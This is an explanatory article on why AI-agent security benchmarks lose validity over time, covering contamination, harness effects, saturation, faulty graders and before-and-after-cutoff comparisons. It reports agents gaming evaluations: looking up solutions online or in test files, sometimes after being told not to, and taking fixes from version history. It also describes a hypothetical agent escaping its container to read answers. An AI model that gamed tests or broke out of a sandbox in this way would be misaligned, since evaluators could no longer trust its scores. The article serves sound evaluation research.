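# How security benchmarks for AI agents go out of date

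## What a security benchmark fixes in place and what changes around it

A security benchmark for AI agents is a fixed set of automatically graded tasks that measures how well an agent attacks software, defends it, or resists attack itself. An agent here is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, over many steps. AI companies quote benchmark scores in the documents they publish with new models, and government institutes run similar tests. The tasks stay the same from run to run so that readers can compare scores. But software, attackers and models keep changing, and the benchmark gradually loses validity as they become less like they were when it was built. This loss is called staleness. Updating the tasks can reduce staleness, but it makes old and new scores harder to compare. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a survey that covers 11 security benchmarks,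 lists as an open question how a benchmark can keep its scores comparable over the years while models, tools and environments change.

### One task, piece by piece

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 tasks built from old vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its makers did not intend. One task concerns a program that opens image files in the MNG format. In an old version, the function that reads these files mishandles one kind of data block when the block is shorter than five bytes, and the program reads memory beyond the space it reserved. The developers later patched this flaw, and the task uses the version from just before the patch.

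The agent gets the source code of that version, a compiled copy in a container (a sealed package that holds a program and the software it needs), and a short description of the flaw. A typical CyberGym task has about 390,000 lines of code and a 24-word description. The agent must produce a proof of concept, which here means a file that crashes the program by triggering this particular flaw.

A language model cannot open files or run programs on its own. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools and instructions and limits its turns, tokens or time. Wang and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in a harness called OpenHands, with at most 100 rounds per task. On the MNG task, the model searched the code for words from the description and found the function. It also came across a sample image, installed a tool for viewing raw bytes and wrote a malformed file. The program did not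 crash on that file until the model added a single null byte.

The grader is a program that runs the agent's file on the versions from before and after the patch. Both versions contain sanitizers, built-in checks that stop a program when it touches memory it should not touch. The agent passes if the old version crashes and the patched version does not, because a file that crashes both has hit some other flaw. The score is the percentage of tasks the agent passes. In 2025 the best result was 22.0%, from GPT-5 with high reasoning effort on a subset of 300 tasks.

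A benchmark score describes a model and a harness together, tested on a particular version of a program and judged by a particular grader. Attributing it to the model alone, as people usually do, is a little misleading. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, and ran GPT-5.5 in three ways. With a plain harness, GPT-5.5 gained controlled access to the engine's memory on 13 flaws. It did so on 22 with automatic reminders during the run, and on 20 with OpenAI's own command-line harness. The same reminders cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's total from 16 to 8.

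### Old flaws in the place of new ones

Many of these tasks come from public records. Each entry in the catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities has an identifier that begins with CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). The US National Vulnerability Database adds a severity score from 0 to 10 and a category of weakness, according to *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*. CVE-Bench takes its tasks, 40 critical flaws in web applications, from that database. A vulnerability that is already public is called an N-day, while one that the software's makers don't yet know about is called a zero-day.

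People worry most about zero-days, but nobody can build a fixed test from undiscovered flaws, so benchmark builders use N-days and withhold information. At CyberGym's hardest setting, the agent receives the code without a description of the flaw, as though no one had reported it. At the easiest setting, it also receives the patch, like an attacker who studies a published fix to target users who have not installed it.

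The hardest setting, which gives the model no description of the flaw, simulates finding an unknown flaw only if the model has not already read about it. The knowledge cutoff, the date after which nothing entered a model's training data, is therefore important. Wang and colleagues had 142 vulnerabilities from after GPT-4.1's cutoff, and the model reproduced 5 of them without a description.

### The main kinds of benchmark

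CyberGym and ExploitBench start from flaws in real software. Other benchmarks use capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles from hacking competitions in which the player breaks into a deliberately weak system to retrieve a secret string, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) collects 40 of them from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. In one, the source code of a login page contains the username and password, and a mistake in how the site compares values lets the player skip the one-time code. The fastest human teams took between 2 minutes and almost 25 hours, depending on the challenge. Zhang and colleagues chose recent competitions so that models would be less likely to have seen the answers, and intended the benchmark to "remain relevant for years to come".

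A cyber range is a larger test environment, a simulated network in which the agent must carry out an attack of many steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute built one called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The agent has to steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), this involves reconnaissance, credential theft, movement between machines and reverse engineering. No defenders watch the network, and the agent is not penalized for triggering alerts.

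Prompt-injection suites test whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in material it reads, such as an email. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings (office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking), along with a handful of attacker goals for each setting, such as sending money to a stranger's account. Every pairing of a task with an attacker goal from the same setting is one test, which gave 629 tests in the first version. By June 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counted more than 900, so readers can't tell which tests an AgentDojo score covers unless it is reported with the version.

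### BrokenBench and the case for rapid decay

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, a short article by Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (May 2026), states the problem most directly. It names three weaknesses of agent security benchmarks: agents can attack the benchmark itself; the benchmark goes out of date, which the article calls "temporal staleness"; and chance, the agent's own code and outside sources of information make its results uncertain at run time.

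To illustrate all three, they invented a benchmark called BrokenBench. It gives an agent C programs in containers, each with one known vulnerability. The agent must name the type of flaw, locate the faulty function and write a working exploit. The answers are stored on the host computer, outside the container. In one scenario, the agent breaks out of its container and reads the answers. In another, it writes a testing tool that crashes because of a bug in the tool itself, and the grader credits the agent with a discovery.

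The staleness scenario can happen without any misbehaviour. BrokenBench comes out in 2024. By 2026, the developers of the real programs have patched most of the flaws, and detailed explanations have appeared in CVE databases and on blogs. An agent trained in 2026 scores considerably higher than its predecessors because it has memorised the published fixes. The benchmark also lacks the kinds of vulnerability that have become common by 2026.

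Upstream patches don't change the programs in the containers, which are exactly as vulnerable as they were in 2024. But the patches make the answers public, which raises the score. They also remove the flaws from the software that people run, which makes the score less informative without changing it.

Abdelnabi and colleagues think security benchmarks go out of date faster than most because disclosures and patches arrive continuously. A test built on last year's CVEs measures familiarity with last year's problems. They cite as a precedent the datasets for detecting network intrusions, which researchers kept using for more than a decade although the data were obsolete within two years.

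The argument is plausible but not demonstrated. BrokenBench is fictional, so its rising score is a prediction. When Wang and colleagues looked for such an effect in CyberGym, they found no significant difference between flaws from before and after the models' cutoffs. The article also does not measure how quickly other benchmarks go out of date, and some do so quickly. In *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced a 100% score on ExploitBench and, in the same paragraph, 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The constant flow of disclosures is a reason to expect security tests to leak and become unrepresentative sooner than other tests, but not a reason to expect models to reach top scores on them sooner.

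### Five things that change after release

Scores can rise through contamination, which is a model's exposure to material that gives the answer away. Each generation of models trains on more recent text, and CyberGym's newest vulnerability dates from 21 April 2025. When Wang and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 88 of the tasks were more recent than its training cutoff. A model whose training data run past 21 April 2025 has no tasks more recent than its cutoff. Contamination can also happen during the test, if an agent with internet access looks up an answer.

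A benchmark's score does not change when different vulnerabilities become typical. CyberGym consists of memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs. If attackers turned to other weaknesses, an agent that reproduces half of CyberGym's flaws would still reproduce half of them, but its score would be less relevant to the attacks people face. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest revising the tasks as statisticians revise the basket of goods in a consumer price index.

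Changes in software and tools can raise or lower a benchmark score. Changes in the packages used to build a test environment may disable a flaw or alter how it appears, so Lee and Brumley fixed every package they could to the date of the original experiment. A better harness raises the score of an unchanged model. The clearest measured loss comes from OSWorld, which tests agents on everyday computer work rather than security. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's web-browser section no longer worked because the websites had changed, which lowered the score of a leading open-source agent by 28 percentage points.

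Defences improve against whatever the test contains. In a prompt-injection suite, a defence scores well when few attacks succeed, but Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is extremely easy to build a weak defence that stops any one specific attack. In their experiments, attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best agents, and in 8% once they added a detector. Those attacks were static, meaning they were written in advance, whereas an adaptive attacker revises the attack in response to the defence. A defence tuned to a fixed list can therefore keep scoring better without becoming safer.

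Scores also rise because models really do improve. But near the maximum score, a benchmark can no longer tell models apart, which is called saturation. In May 2026 the best model Lee and Brumley tested achieved full control on 18 of their 41 flaws; OpenAI's perfect score came four months later. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a similar jump on Zero Energy, the most difficult range the institute has built so far. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, and the two newer models solved it in every completed run. The range therefore clearly separates the newer models from GPT-5.6 Sol but not from each other. There was also confusion over whether Claude Mythos Preview was really better than GPT-5.5 at hacking, and Epoch AI, a research group, traced some of it to benchmarks on which scores were already close to the maximum.

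A benchmark score combines the effects of all this in one number. Wang and colleagues reported 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 on CyberGym in 2025. In April 2026, according to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, Anthropic reported 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview, though the site warns that the published results come from different set-ups and are not directly comparable. Greater ability surely explains much of the rise. But the harness may also have changed, and Mythos Preview may have been exposed to information about more of the flaws. We cannot tell from the two percentages alone how much each factor contributed.

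### Faults from the first day

A benchmark can give wrong scores without being out of date. Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a sound benchmark: an agent should be able to solve a task only if it has the ability being tested (task validity), and the grader should report success only when the agent has solved the task (outcome validity). CVE-Bench failed the second condition from the start. In one of its attacks, the attacker makes a database pause when a guess is correct and learns the answer from the delay. The grader only searched the database log for the command SLEEP, so an agent could pass by writing that word anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. This flaw inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points.

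The OSWorld tasks broke only after release, when the websites changed, so the early OSWorld scores may be fine. The early CVE-Bench scores are wrong because the grader was faulty from the start. Once the grader was repaired, the repair held, but a test that depends on live websites will break again. The Zero Energy range, like CVE-Bench, was faulty from the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a set-up error, unrelated to the range's age, gave the models a head start.

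Some faults are present when a benchmark is released but affect scores only once agents improve. The hole in BrokenBench's container, for example, distorts nothing until an agent is good enough to find it. An old score from a weak model can therefore be sound while a new score from a strong model is not, even though the test has not changed.

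## How published vulnerabilities reach the models under test

People use ownCloud to run their own file-sharing servers. Version 10.11.0, from July 2022, had a flaw that let attackers get past the login by exploiting pre-signed links, web addresses that should themselves prove that the visitor has permission. The flaw became public in November 2023 as CVE-2023-49105, and the developers fixed it in version 10.13.3. *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes the 2022 version as a target in its benchmark of 13 Android apps and the servers behind them. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke in through the same flaw.

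GPT-5.6 Sol's training data extends to February 2026, more than two years after the flaw was disclosed. The agent also opened the public advisory on the flaw during the run. The exploit worked, but Zhang and colleagues count it as a reconstruction of a known attack, not a discovery. Nobody can say how much of it came from the model's memory, the advisory or the model's own analysis of the code.

### From patch to training data

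Most published flaws leave a similar public record. The developers write a patch, which anyone can read if the project is open source. They publish an advisory, a notice that tells users which versions are at risk, and the flaw gets a CVE entry. Researchers may explain it on their blogs, and someone may post a working exploit. The training data for later models may include all of this material.

A vulnerability can become public before its CVE entry appears. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang et al., 2026) describes a flaw in cilium/ebpf, a Go library. The developers merged the fix on 27 May 2026, and the entry for CVE-2026-10722 appeared on 3 June. The flaw's CVE date would make it look new to a model with a knowledge cutoff between those dates, even though the model could have read the fix. For 48 of CheckerBench's 300 tasks, the CVE record mentions a public event that happened before the record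 was published.

### Four routes to a higher score

Age raises a score most obviously when a model recalls the specific flaw or its fix. A model that remembered the MNG flaw from CyberGym would know what kind of file to write and could skip searching the code.

A model can also know a program well without having read about the flaw. The source code of popular open-source projects is widely available online, and benchmarks draw heavily on these projects. For example, 107 of CheckerBench's 300 tasks come from the Linux kernel. Familiarity with a code base is partly a real skill, since someone who knows the kernel will also find new flaws in it faster. But the score is misleading when readers use it to predict how the model will do on software it has never seen, such as a company's private code.

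Training on a benchmark's format may raise scores too. Abdelnabi and colleagues use the word "benchmaxxing" for fine-tuning a model on the formats and test environments of benchmarks. They suggest that a model may do better because it has learned how capture-the-flag challenges or multiple-choice security questions usually work, even if it has seen none of the actual tasks. They offer no experiment to test this hypothesis. If it is true, neither keeping the tasks out of the training data nor writing new tasks in the same format would fully solve the problem.

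Lastly, the agent can look up the answer during the test. It may search the web or read the project's version history, the record of every change to the code, which sometimes includes the fix. Unlike the other routes, lookup needs no new training. As more write-ups appear online, an unchanged model can score higher on the same test a year later.

### What familiarity does to a score

A simple formula shows how much familiar tasks can matter. Let f be the share of tasks that are familiar to the model, a its success rate on those tasks, and b its success rate on the unfamiliar ones. The score S is then

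S = f·a + (1 − f)·b

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 80% of familiar tasks and 30% of unfamiliar ones (a = 0.8, b = 0.3). When the benchmark is new, no task is familiar, so f = 0 and the score is 30%. Some years later, a model of the same ability is tested, but its training data covers 60% of the tasks, so f = 0.6. Its score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60, or 60%, which is double the earlier score with no gain in ability.

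The formula is equivalent to S = b + f·(a − b), where the second term is the inflation. It is large only if many tasks are familiar and familiarity helps a lot. If models improved until they solved 70% of unfamiliar tasks and still 80% of familiar ones, the same 60% share of familiar tasks would add 6 points instead of 30. So contamination distorts the scores of weak models more than those of models that could have solved most tasks anyway.

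Researchers cannot tell from the score alone how much of it is inflation. They can try to estimate a and b by comparing scores on flaws from before and after the knowledge cutoff, or they can alter the tasks to lower f. The formula also treats familiarity as all or nothing and assumes that familiar and unfamiliar tasks are equally hard. If famous flaws are easier than obscure ones, part of the difference between a and b is due to difficulty.

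### Audits of lookup during the test

Lookup is the easiest route to measure because it leaves traces in the transcript. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson et al., 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models with web search on 23 Cybench challenges of medium difficulty. Each model tried each challenge once under each of three sets of instructions: one had no rule about looking up answers, one forbade it, and one listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. This gave 1,518 transcripts. An AI judge read all of them, a pattern-matching program searched for signs that the judge had missed, and a human reviewer settled the remaining disagreements.

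When no rule forbade looking up solutions, the models passed 41.5% of their attempts. But in 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%), the model had searched for the solution online or in the files of the test environment. The pass rate falls to 26.1% if those 78 count as failures. All but one of the models looked for a solution this way at least once, nearly always through web search. Kouremetis and colleagues call this cheating, which is a little harsh for runs in which the agent had a search tool and no instruction against using it this way.

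The lower figure probably understates what the models can do, because a model that looks up an answer may also be able to find it alone. With no rule against lookup, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges, only 8 of them cleanly. When the instructions forbade lookup, it passed 20, all cleanly. GPT-5.4 went from 2 clean passes to 9. Across the models, the clean rate rose from 26.1% to 36.0%. Lookup therefore probably inflated the average score by closer to 5 points than 15, though each model tried each challenge only once per condition, so the results for single models are noisy.

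Earlier audits of Cybench found far less cheating. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found it in about 0.3% of its logs, and a team led by Stein and Brown found it in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%. In the MobileCybench audit, the agent fetched a public advisory or CVE page in 4 of 124 successful runs, a similarly low 3.2%.

The figures differ partly because the teams counted differently. A share of all logs is smaller than a share of successes if agents fail often. The Dreadnode team also counted a web search as cheating if the query named the challenge or the competition, whether or not the model found a solution, while Stein and Brown's team counted only confirmed cases. Dreadnode's highest figure comes from runs with no rule against lookup. Other test set-ups may include such a rule, which would suppress the behaviour.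 In Dreadnode's own runs, the share of tainted passes fell to 14.7% under the plain rule and 5.9% under the threatening one.

It also matters whether a solution or advisory has been published. Players have published solutions to Cybench's challenges. In MobileCybench, agents score by breaking a security rule of the app through any flaw they can find. Zhang and colleagues matched successful attacks to 24 known flaws, 23 of which were unreported until their own work uncovered them. The only older public flaw was in ownCloud. All four lookups happened on that app, where agents read an advisory in a third of the 12 successful runs. About half of the 124 successful runs overall also had restricted network access.

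In three of the four runs where a model read an advisory, the attack that worked used a different flaw from the one in the advisory. In another run, Claude Opus 5 mentioned CVE-2023-49105 without opening an advisory page, so it seems to have recalled it from training. The audit is incomplete because ten of the 124 runs had no surviving transcript, and no transcript can show everything a model remembers.

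A project's version history can leak answers as much as the web can. Kouremetis and colleagues cite an audit by the company Datacurve, which flagged 18–25% of Claude Opus's passes on SWE-bench Pro because the model had taken the answer from the project's history. SWE-bench Pro tests coding, so the rate may differ for security benchmarks, but many of those are built from the same kind of repository.

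### Renaming the code

Recall is harder to measure than lookup. CheckerBench could not rely on dates, because only three of its 300 flaws got their CVE entry after Claude Opus 4.8 was released, and even fewer after the other models were released. He et al. therefore tried to disguise familiar code.

In a CheckerBench task, the agent receives the patch for a flaw and must write a checker, a small program that scans source code for that kind of flaw. The checker should raise an alarm on the unpatched code but not on the patched code. For 100 of the tasks, He and colleagues made two additional versions. In one, they reworded the instructions. In the other, they also replaced names in the code, such as those of functions and variables, with other meaningful names, without changing what the code did. In a separate test without tools, they showed the models the unpatched code and asked for the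 CVE number.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Success, original task | 43% | 55% |
| Success, reworded | 42% | 54% |
| Success, reworded and renamed | 39% | 52% |
| Named the CVE, reworded | 10% | 8% |
| Named the CVE, reworded and renamed | 1% | 1% |

Renaming the code reduced recall of the CVE number by 9 and 7 percentage points, almost to zero, but reduced the success rate by only 3 and 2 points. He et al. conclude that recognising a flaw brings only limited gains in this test.

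The conclusion is reasonable for the overall score but weaker than it looks. The models recognised only 10% and 8% of the flaws before the renaming, so renaming could not have lowered their scores by much more than that. By the formula, a fall of 9 points in f and 3 points in S implies that recognition raised the chance of success on those tasks by about 33 percentage points, a large effect. For DeepSeek the figure is about 29. But these estimates rest on two or three tasks out of 100, with one run per version. In Dreadnode's study, a model's result on a challenge changed 18.9% of the time between two runs without any lookup. At that rate, two runs over 100 tasks would typically differ by about four points by chance, so the true effect of renaming could be zero or considerably larger than 3 points.

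CheckerBench gives the agent the patch, so a model gains little from remembering it. Recall could help much more in a test where the agent must find the flaw itself. The CVE number is also a narrow measure of memory, since a model may know a flaw well without knowing its number. Code with new names may be harder to read, so some of the fall in performance may have nothing to do with memory.

### Countermeasures and their limits

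Benchmark builders can close some of these routes without replacing any tasks. The easiest step is to remove the version history and give the agent only a snapshot of the code. This prevents the agent from reading the fix in the project's own records, but it could still find the fix on the web or recall it from the model's memory. *VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) removed the history and also kept the answers outside the agent's container.

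Blocking network access cuts agents off from most of the web. In half of MobileCybench's test conditions, the agents got only a scrambled copy of the app, without its source code, and a proxy (a program that filters network traffic) restricted their access. In 15 of the 61 successful runs under these conditions, the agent tried to reach the project's public source code, and the proxy blocked every attempt. But some models have built-in web search that bypasses the proxy, so Zhang and colleagues had to check the transcripts for searches. Blocking the network also makes the test less realistic, because real attackers can use the internet.

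An instruction not to look up answers is easy to add and, as the Dreadnode results show, works fairly well but not reliably. Even when threatened with automatic failure, eight of the 22 models had at least one tainted pass. Seven models began searching the test environment for answers, which they had not done before.

VEX-Bench lets agents read about known flaws on the web, but the answers to its 75 tasks have not been published. Each task names a known flaw in an outside package that a software project uses. The agent must decide whether the flaw endangers the project, and if not, why not. For example, the package might contain the faulty function, but the project never calls it. Five annotators worked out the answers by hand, at roughly half an hour per case.

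Shi and colleagues checked whether the answers had leaked. They took the cases from pull requests, which are proposed code changes that developers discuss in public. Only three of the 75 discussions considered whether the flaw was exploitable, and none contained the annotators' answer. They also asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to continue the text of 19 of these pull requests from memory. The 38 attempts produced one exact match, which was ten tokens long and repeated a title already in the prompt. This is decent evidence that the models had not memorised the discussions, although a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

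The protection weakens once the benchmark is out, because Shi and colleagues include the answers in the released data, and later models may train on them. MobileCybench has a similar problem, since six of its 23 new flaws already have public CVE entries, and Zhang and colleagues plan to release their reference material for the others as the fixes ship. The training data for a 2027 model could describe many flaws that were secret when the benchmark was new.

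Benchmark builders can help detect leaks by putting a canary, a unique random string, into the benchmark's files. If a model can later reproduce the string, the files were probably in its training data. Abdelnabi and colleagues also propose hiding canaries in places that an agent has no legitimate reason to visit during the test, such as the files that hold the answers. If an agent outputs one of these canaries, it has accessed a place it should not have, and its score should not count.

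A canary string marks only the files that contain it. The patch and advisory for the ownCloud flaw, and any blog posts about it, contain no canary, so a model could learn the whole attack from them without training on any marked file.

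## Scores on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after training

Researchers can look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training data cutoff. This comparison, called a temporal split, works on any benchmark with dated tasks and doesn't require access to the training data.

The results so far disagree. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench but scored 39% on a set of newer flaws in the same browser engine. On Linux kernel bugs, an earlier OpenAI model scored only six points lower on the newer ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers built their comparisons.

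### Building a fair comparison

Researchers start by dating each task. The relevant date is when the answer first became public, which can be earlier than the CVE entry, as it was for the cilium/ebpf fix. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the date on which developers submitted the patch. Its tasks come from KernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for working attacks on the Linux kernel. The patch date is imperfect because the write-ups and attack code come out only after a grace period. A bug patched just before a model's cutoff goes in the older group, even though the model may have trained on the patch but not the attack. Such cases make the two groups more alike, so comparing their scores can understate the effect.

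Researchers also have to choose a date for the model. The obvious choice is the knowledge cutoff, but some studies use the release date, which can be many months later. Splitting by release date puts vulnerabilities disclosed between the two dates in the older group, even though they are new to the model. If memory helps, these unseen tasks lower the older group's score and make the benefit look smaller. But the release date is public for every model, whereas developers don't always state a cutoff, and a stated cutoff may not cover the later stages of training.

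The researchers then subtract the success rate on the newer tasks from the rate on the older ones. The resulting gap G has three parts:

G = M + H + chance

Agents can score higher on vulnerabilities disclosed before training because they were exposed to them during training, or because the older tasks are easier for other reasons. A large gap between the scores on older and newer tasks is evidence of contamination only if the second effect is small or researchers can estimate it.

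One way to check H is to compare the two groups on features that affect a task's difficulty. Pu and colleagues did this for race conditions, flaws that appear only when concurrent operations run in a particular order. Their stronger model reproduced 29% of these and 65% of the other bugs, so an uneven mix would have distorted the comparison. But race conditions made up 24.1% of the older group and 23.8% of the newer one. The share of out-of-bounds errors, which were easier than average, was also similar (15.5% and 17.5%). These checks are reassuring, but the groups could still differ in ways that nobody measured.

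A second model can also help if its training cutoff is earlier than all of the tasks. Its training data contains none of the answers, so M is zero and its gap estimates H. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recent model scores 70% on the older tasks and 45% on the newer ones, while the earlier model scores 40% and 30%. The recent model's gap is 25 points and the earlier model's is 10, so exposure accounts for about 15 points. This estimate is rough because harder tasks may not lower a strong model's score and a weak model's score by the same number of points.

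### ExploitBench and the flaws of summer 2026

ExploitBench, the set of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, gives the agent the vulnerable source code, the patch and a short description of each flaw, but no working attack. The agent earns up to 16 "capability flags" for steps that range from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice (arbitrary code execution).

Lee and Brumley knew that models might have read public explanations of these flaws. Their grader therefore changes memory addresses and secret values between rounds and requires an attack to work in every round, so an agent can't succeed by pasting in numbers from an old write-up. In their main set of runs, 429 submissions contained fixed addresses, and none earned credit that way. A model can still remember how an attack works and rebuild it, and Lee and Brumley saw agents use remembered techniques.

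OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% on ExploitBench. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort the company tried. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated the results, and describes one run in which this seems to have happened. In a task on CVE-2023-6702, Astra had the description and the patch but could not build a working attack. It then recalled a different V8 flaw, CVE-2024-0517, and used it to run its own code.

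Astra had memorised a different flaw in the same outdated program, not the answer to the task. A version of V8 from before a given patch also contains flaws that people found later, and more recent training text covers more of them. An old target can therefore get easier with each new generation of models, even if nobody publishes anything more about the flaw the task is supposed to test.

The example also shows that tasks can be hard to date. Lee and Brumley report that all 41 flaws came to light in 2024 or later, but CVE-2023-6702 has a 2023 identifier. The difference doesn't matter for Astra and Sol, because both years are long before their cutoffs. For a model with a cutoff in early 2024, using the wrong year could put the task in the wrong group.

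OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company built a second test from more recent flaws because it was concerned about contamination. This test contains 20 high-severity V8 vulnerabilities from June to August 2026, all disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Both models did far worse on it, but it differs from the original benchmark in several other ways.

| | ExploitBench, as OpenAI ran it | June–August 2026 set |
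|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 41 | 20 |
| Target | V8 on its own | V8 and official Chrome releases for Linux |
| What the score measures | average share of the 16 flags, with full credit for code execution | rate of code execution |
| Repeated attempts | best results of five attempts combined | apparently averaged |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits |

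Sol's fall from 78.5% to 5.5% reflects a change in scoring rules as well as a change of tasks. The original benchmark gives partial credit for steps short of code execution. In Lee and Brumley's plain set-up, for example, GPT-5.5 achieved code execution on none of the 41 flaws, but it reached the faulty code on all 41, triggered the flaw on 27 and gained some control inside the engine on 13. Its average score was between 13% and 34%, depending on how many flags it earned at each level. Under the June–August set's rules, the same performance would have scored 0%. Sol's 78.5% also includes an unknown amount of partial credit.

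Astra's 100% is easier to interpret because code execution is one of the 16 flags, so a perfect score requires it on every flaw. Astra therefore achieved code execution on each of the 41 flaws in at least one of five attempts.

On the new set, OpenAI seems to have averaged over attempts instead. A score of 39.0% on 20 flaws would be 7.8 flaws, and a count of flaws exploited at least once would be a whole number. The company may have averaged over attempts, over V8 and Chrome, or over both. If it averaged over attempts alone, the score under the old best-of-five rule would be between 39% and about 92%. It would be 39% if Astra always succeeded on the same 39% of the flaws and never on the others. It would be about 92% (1 − 0.61⁵) if every attempt on every flaw had the same independent 39% chance of success. Astra's fall could therefore be as small as 8 points or as large as 61.

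OpenAI also notes that some of the new flaws may not allow code execution under the test's conditions, so a score of 100% may be impossible. If only 12 of the 20 could be exploited, Astra's 39.0% would be 65% of the highest possible score. The new test also requires the agent to use the specified flaw, whereas Astra completed the CVE-2023-6702 task by exploiting a different one. The new targets may also have better defences, since according to the system card, the usual hardening is guaranteed only where the old V8 version supports it.

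A third test, ExploitGym, shows that strict rules can lower a score even when the vulnerabilities' dates stay the same. It contains 869 known vulnerabilities, 181 of them in V8. The agent receives an input that triggers a flaw and passes only if it uses that flaw to execute code. Astra solved 42.4% of these tasks, close to its 39.0% on the summer flaws, while Sol solved 30.3%, well above its 11.5%. The comparison is rough because most of ExploitGym's tasks concern the Linux kernel and ordinary C and C++ programs, but it suggests that the rules could explain much of the fall in Astra's score, and that something else, perhaps exposure or harder targets, also lowered Sol's.

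OpenAI calls Sol's score of 5.5% an artifact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit. The score rose to 11.5% when Sol ran into fewer limits.

A cleaner experiment would test Astra on the 41 old flaws with the same targets, limits and averaging used for the new ones, but OpenAI has not published such a result. It also hasn't reported results for an earlier model trained on neither set, which could show how much harder the new flaws are. The drop is good evidence that 100% on ExploitBench overstates what Astra can do with a fresh V8 flaw, but it doesn't measure how much of the 100% came from memory.

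Astra's ability does not come only from memory. During the test on the summer flaws, it found and used two zero-days, which it could not have read about. It also solved 88.0% of the tasks in SRE-Bench in a single attempt, against 55.9% for Sol. In these tasks, the agent has to work out what a compiled program does without its source code. Reverse engineering is a different skill from exploiting V8, but the 19 programs were developed privately, so Astra's score is hard to attribute to published answers.

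### Lower scores after release in LiveCVEBench

*CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a wider comparison, across many software projects. Its benchmark, LiveCVEBench, has 190 tasks that AI agents built from recent CVEs. The agent being tested must repair a flaw instead of exploiting it. It gets a bug report like one a user might write, and tests then check that the flaw is gone and that the program still works. Luo and colleagues ran ten models in four harnesses, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result, 42.3%.

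Nearly every model did worse on vulnerabilities from after its release than on those from before it. The only exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5 when run in the Terminus-2 harness.

Luo and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to familiarity with the projects' code, and less to memorised fixes. The transcripts offer some support for this. Qwen3-Coder made its first successful edit after an average of 6.4 steps on the older vulnerabilities and 10.3 on the newer ones. GPT-5.1-Codex started editing by step 6 on one older task, CVE-2025-10824. On a newer one, CVE-2025-68129, it spent 34 steps exploring and ran out of time.

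Pu and colleagues give GPT-5.1-Codex's knowledge cutoff as 30 September 2024. Luo and colleagues collected CVEs published from May to December 2025, so even the older group came out at least seven months after the cutoff. Unless a fix was public long before its CVE entry, the model's training data covered neither group, yet the model still did worse on the newer one.

So memory of the published vulnerabilities can't fully explain the gap, at least for this model. Familiarity with the code could still contribute, because a project can be years older than its latest flaw. But then the important difference between the groups is which projects they contain. The benchmark draws its 190 tasks from 153 repositories, so the older and newer tasks mostly concern different software. If the newer tasks involve more obscure or complicated projects, a model would do worse on them regardless of its training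 date. In the formula above, that part of the gap belongs to H, not M.

Luo and colleagues conclude from the drop that existing benchmarks may be contaminated and that the mix of vulnerabilities is changing. Either could cause the drop, and splitting the scores by date alone doesn't distinguish between them. Some of the groups of newer vulnerabilities must also be small. For a model released in mid-November 2025, only about six weeks of the collection period remain.

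LiveCVEBench's results still suggest that a company choosing a model by its score on older vulnerabilities should expect somewhat worse results on new ones, whatever the cause. The evidence that exposure during training makes the score less useful is weaker than the before-and-after comparison first suggests.

### Little or no drop on Linux kernel bugs

Pu and colleagues kept the software the same by basing all 100 tasks on the Linux kernel, with patches dating from 2023 to 2025. In each task, the agent gets the patch for a flaw and a virtual machine running the kernel from just before that patch. Without searching the internet, it must write a program that uses the flaw to crash the kernel. Its tools let it read the source code, restart the machine and inspect the kernel's memory.

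The researchers tested GPT-5.1 Codex Max at very high reasoning effort and GPT-5.1 Codex at medium effort. Both models have a training cutoff of September 2024, with 58 bugs disclosed before it and 42 after.

| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 34 of 58 (58.6%) | 22 of 42 (52.4%) | 6.2 points |
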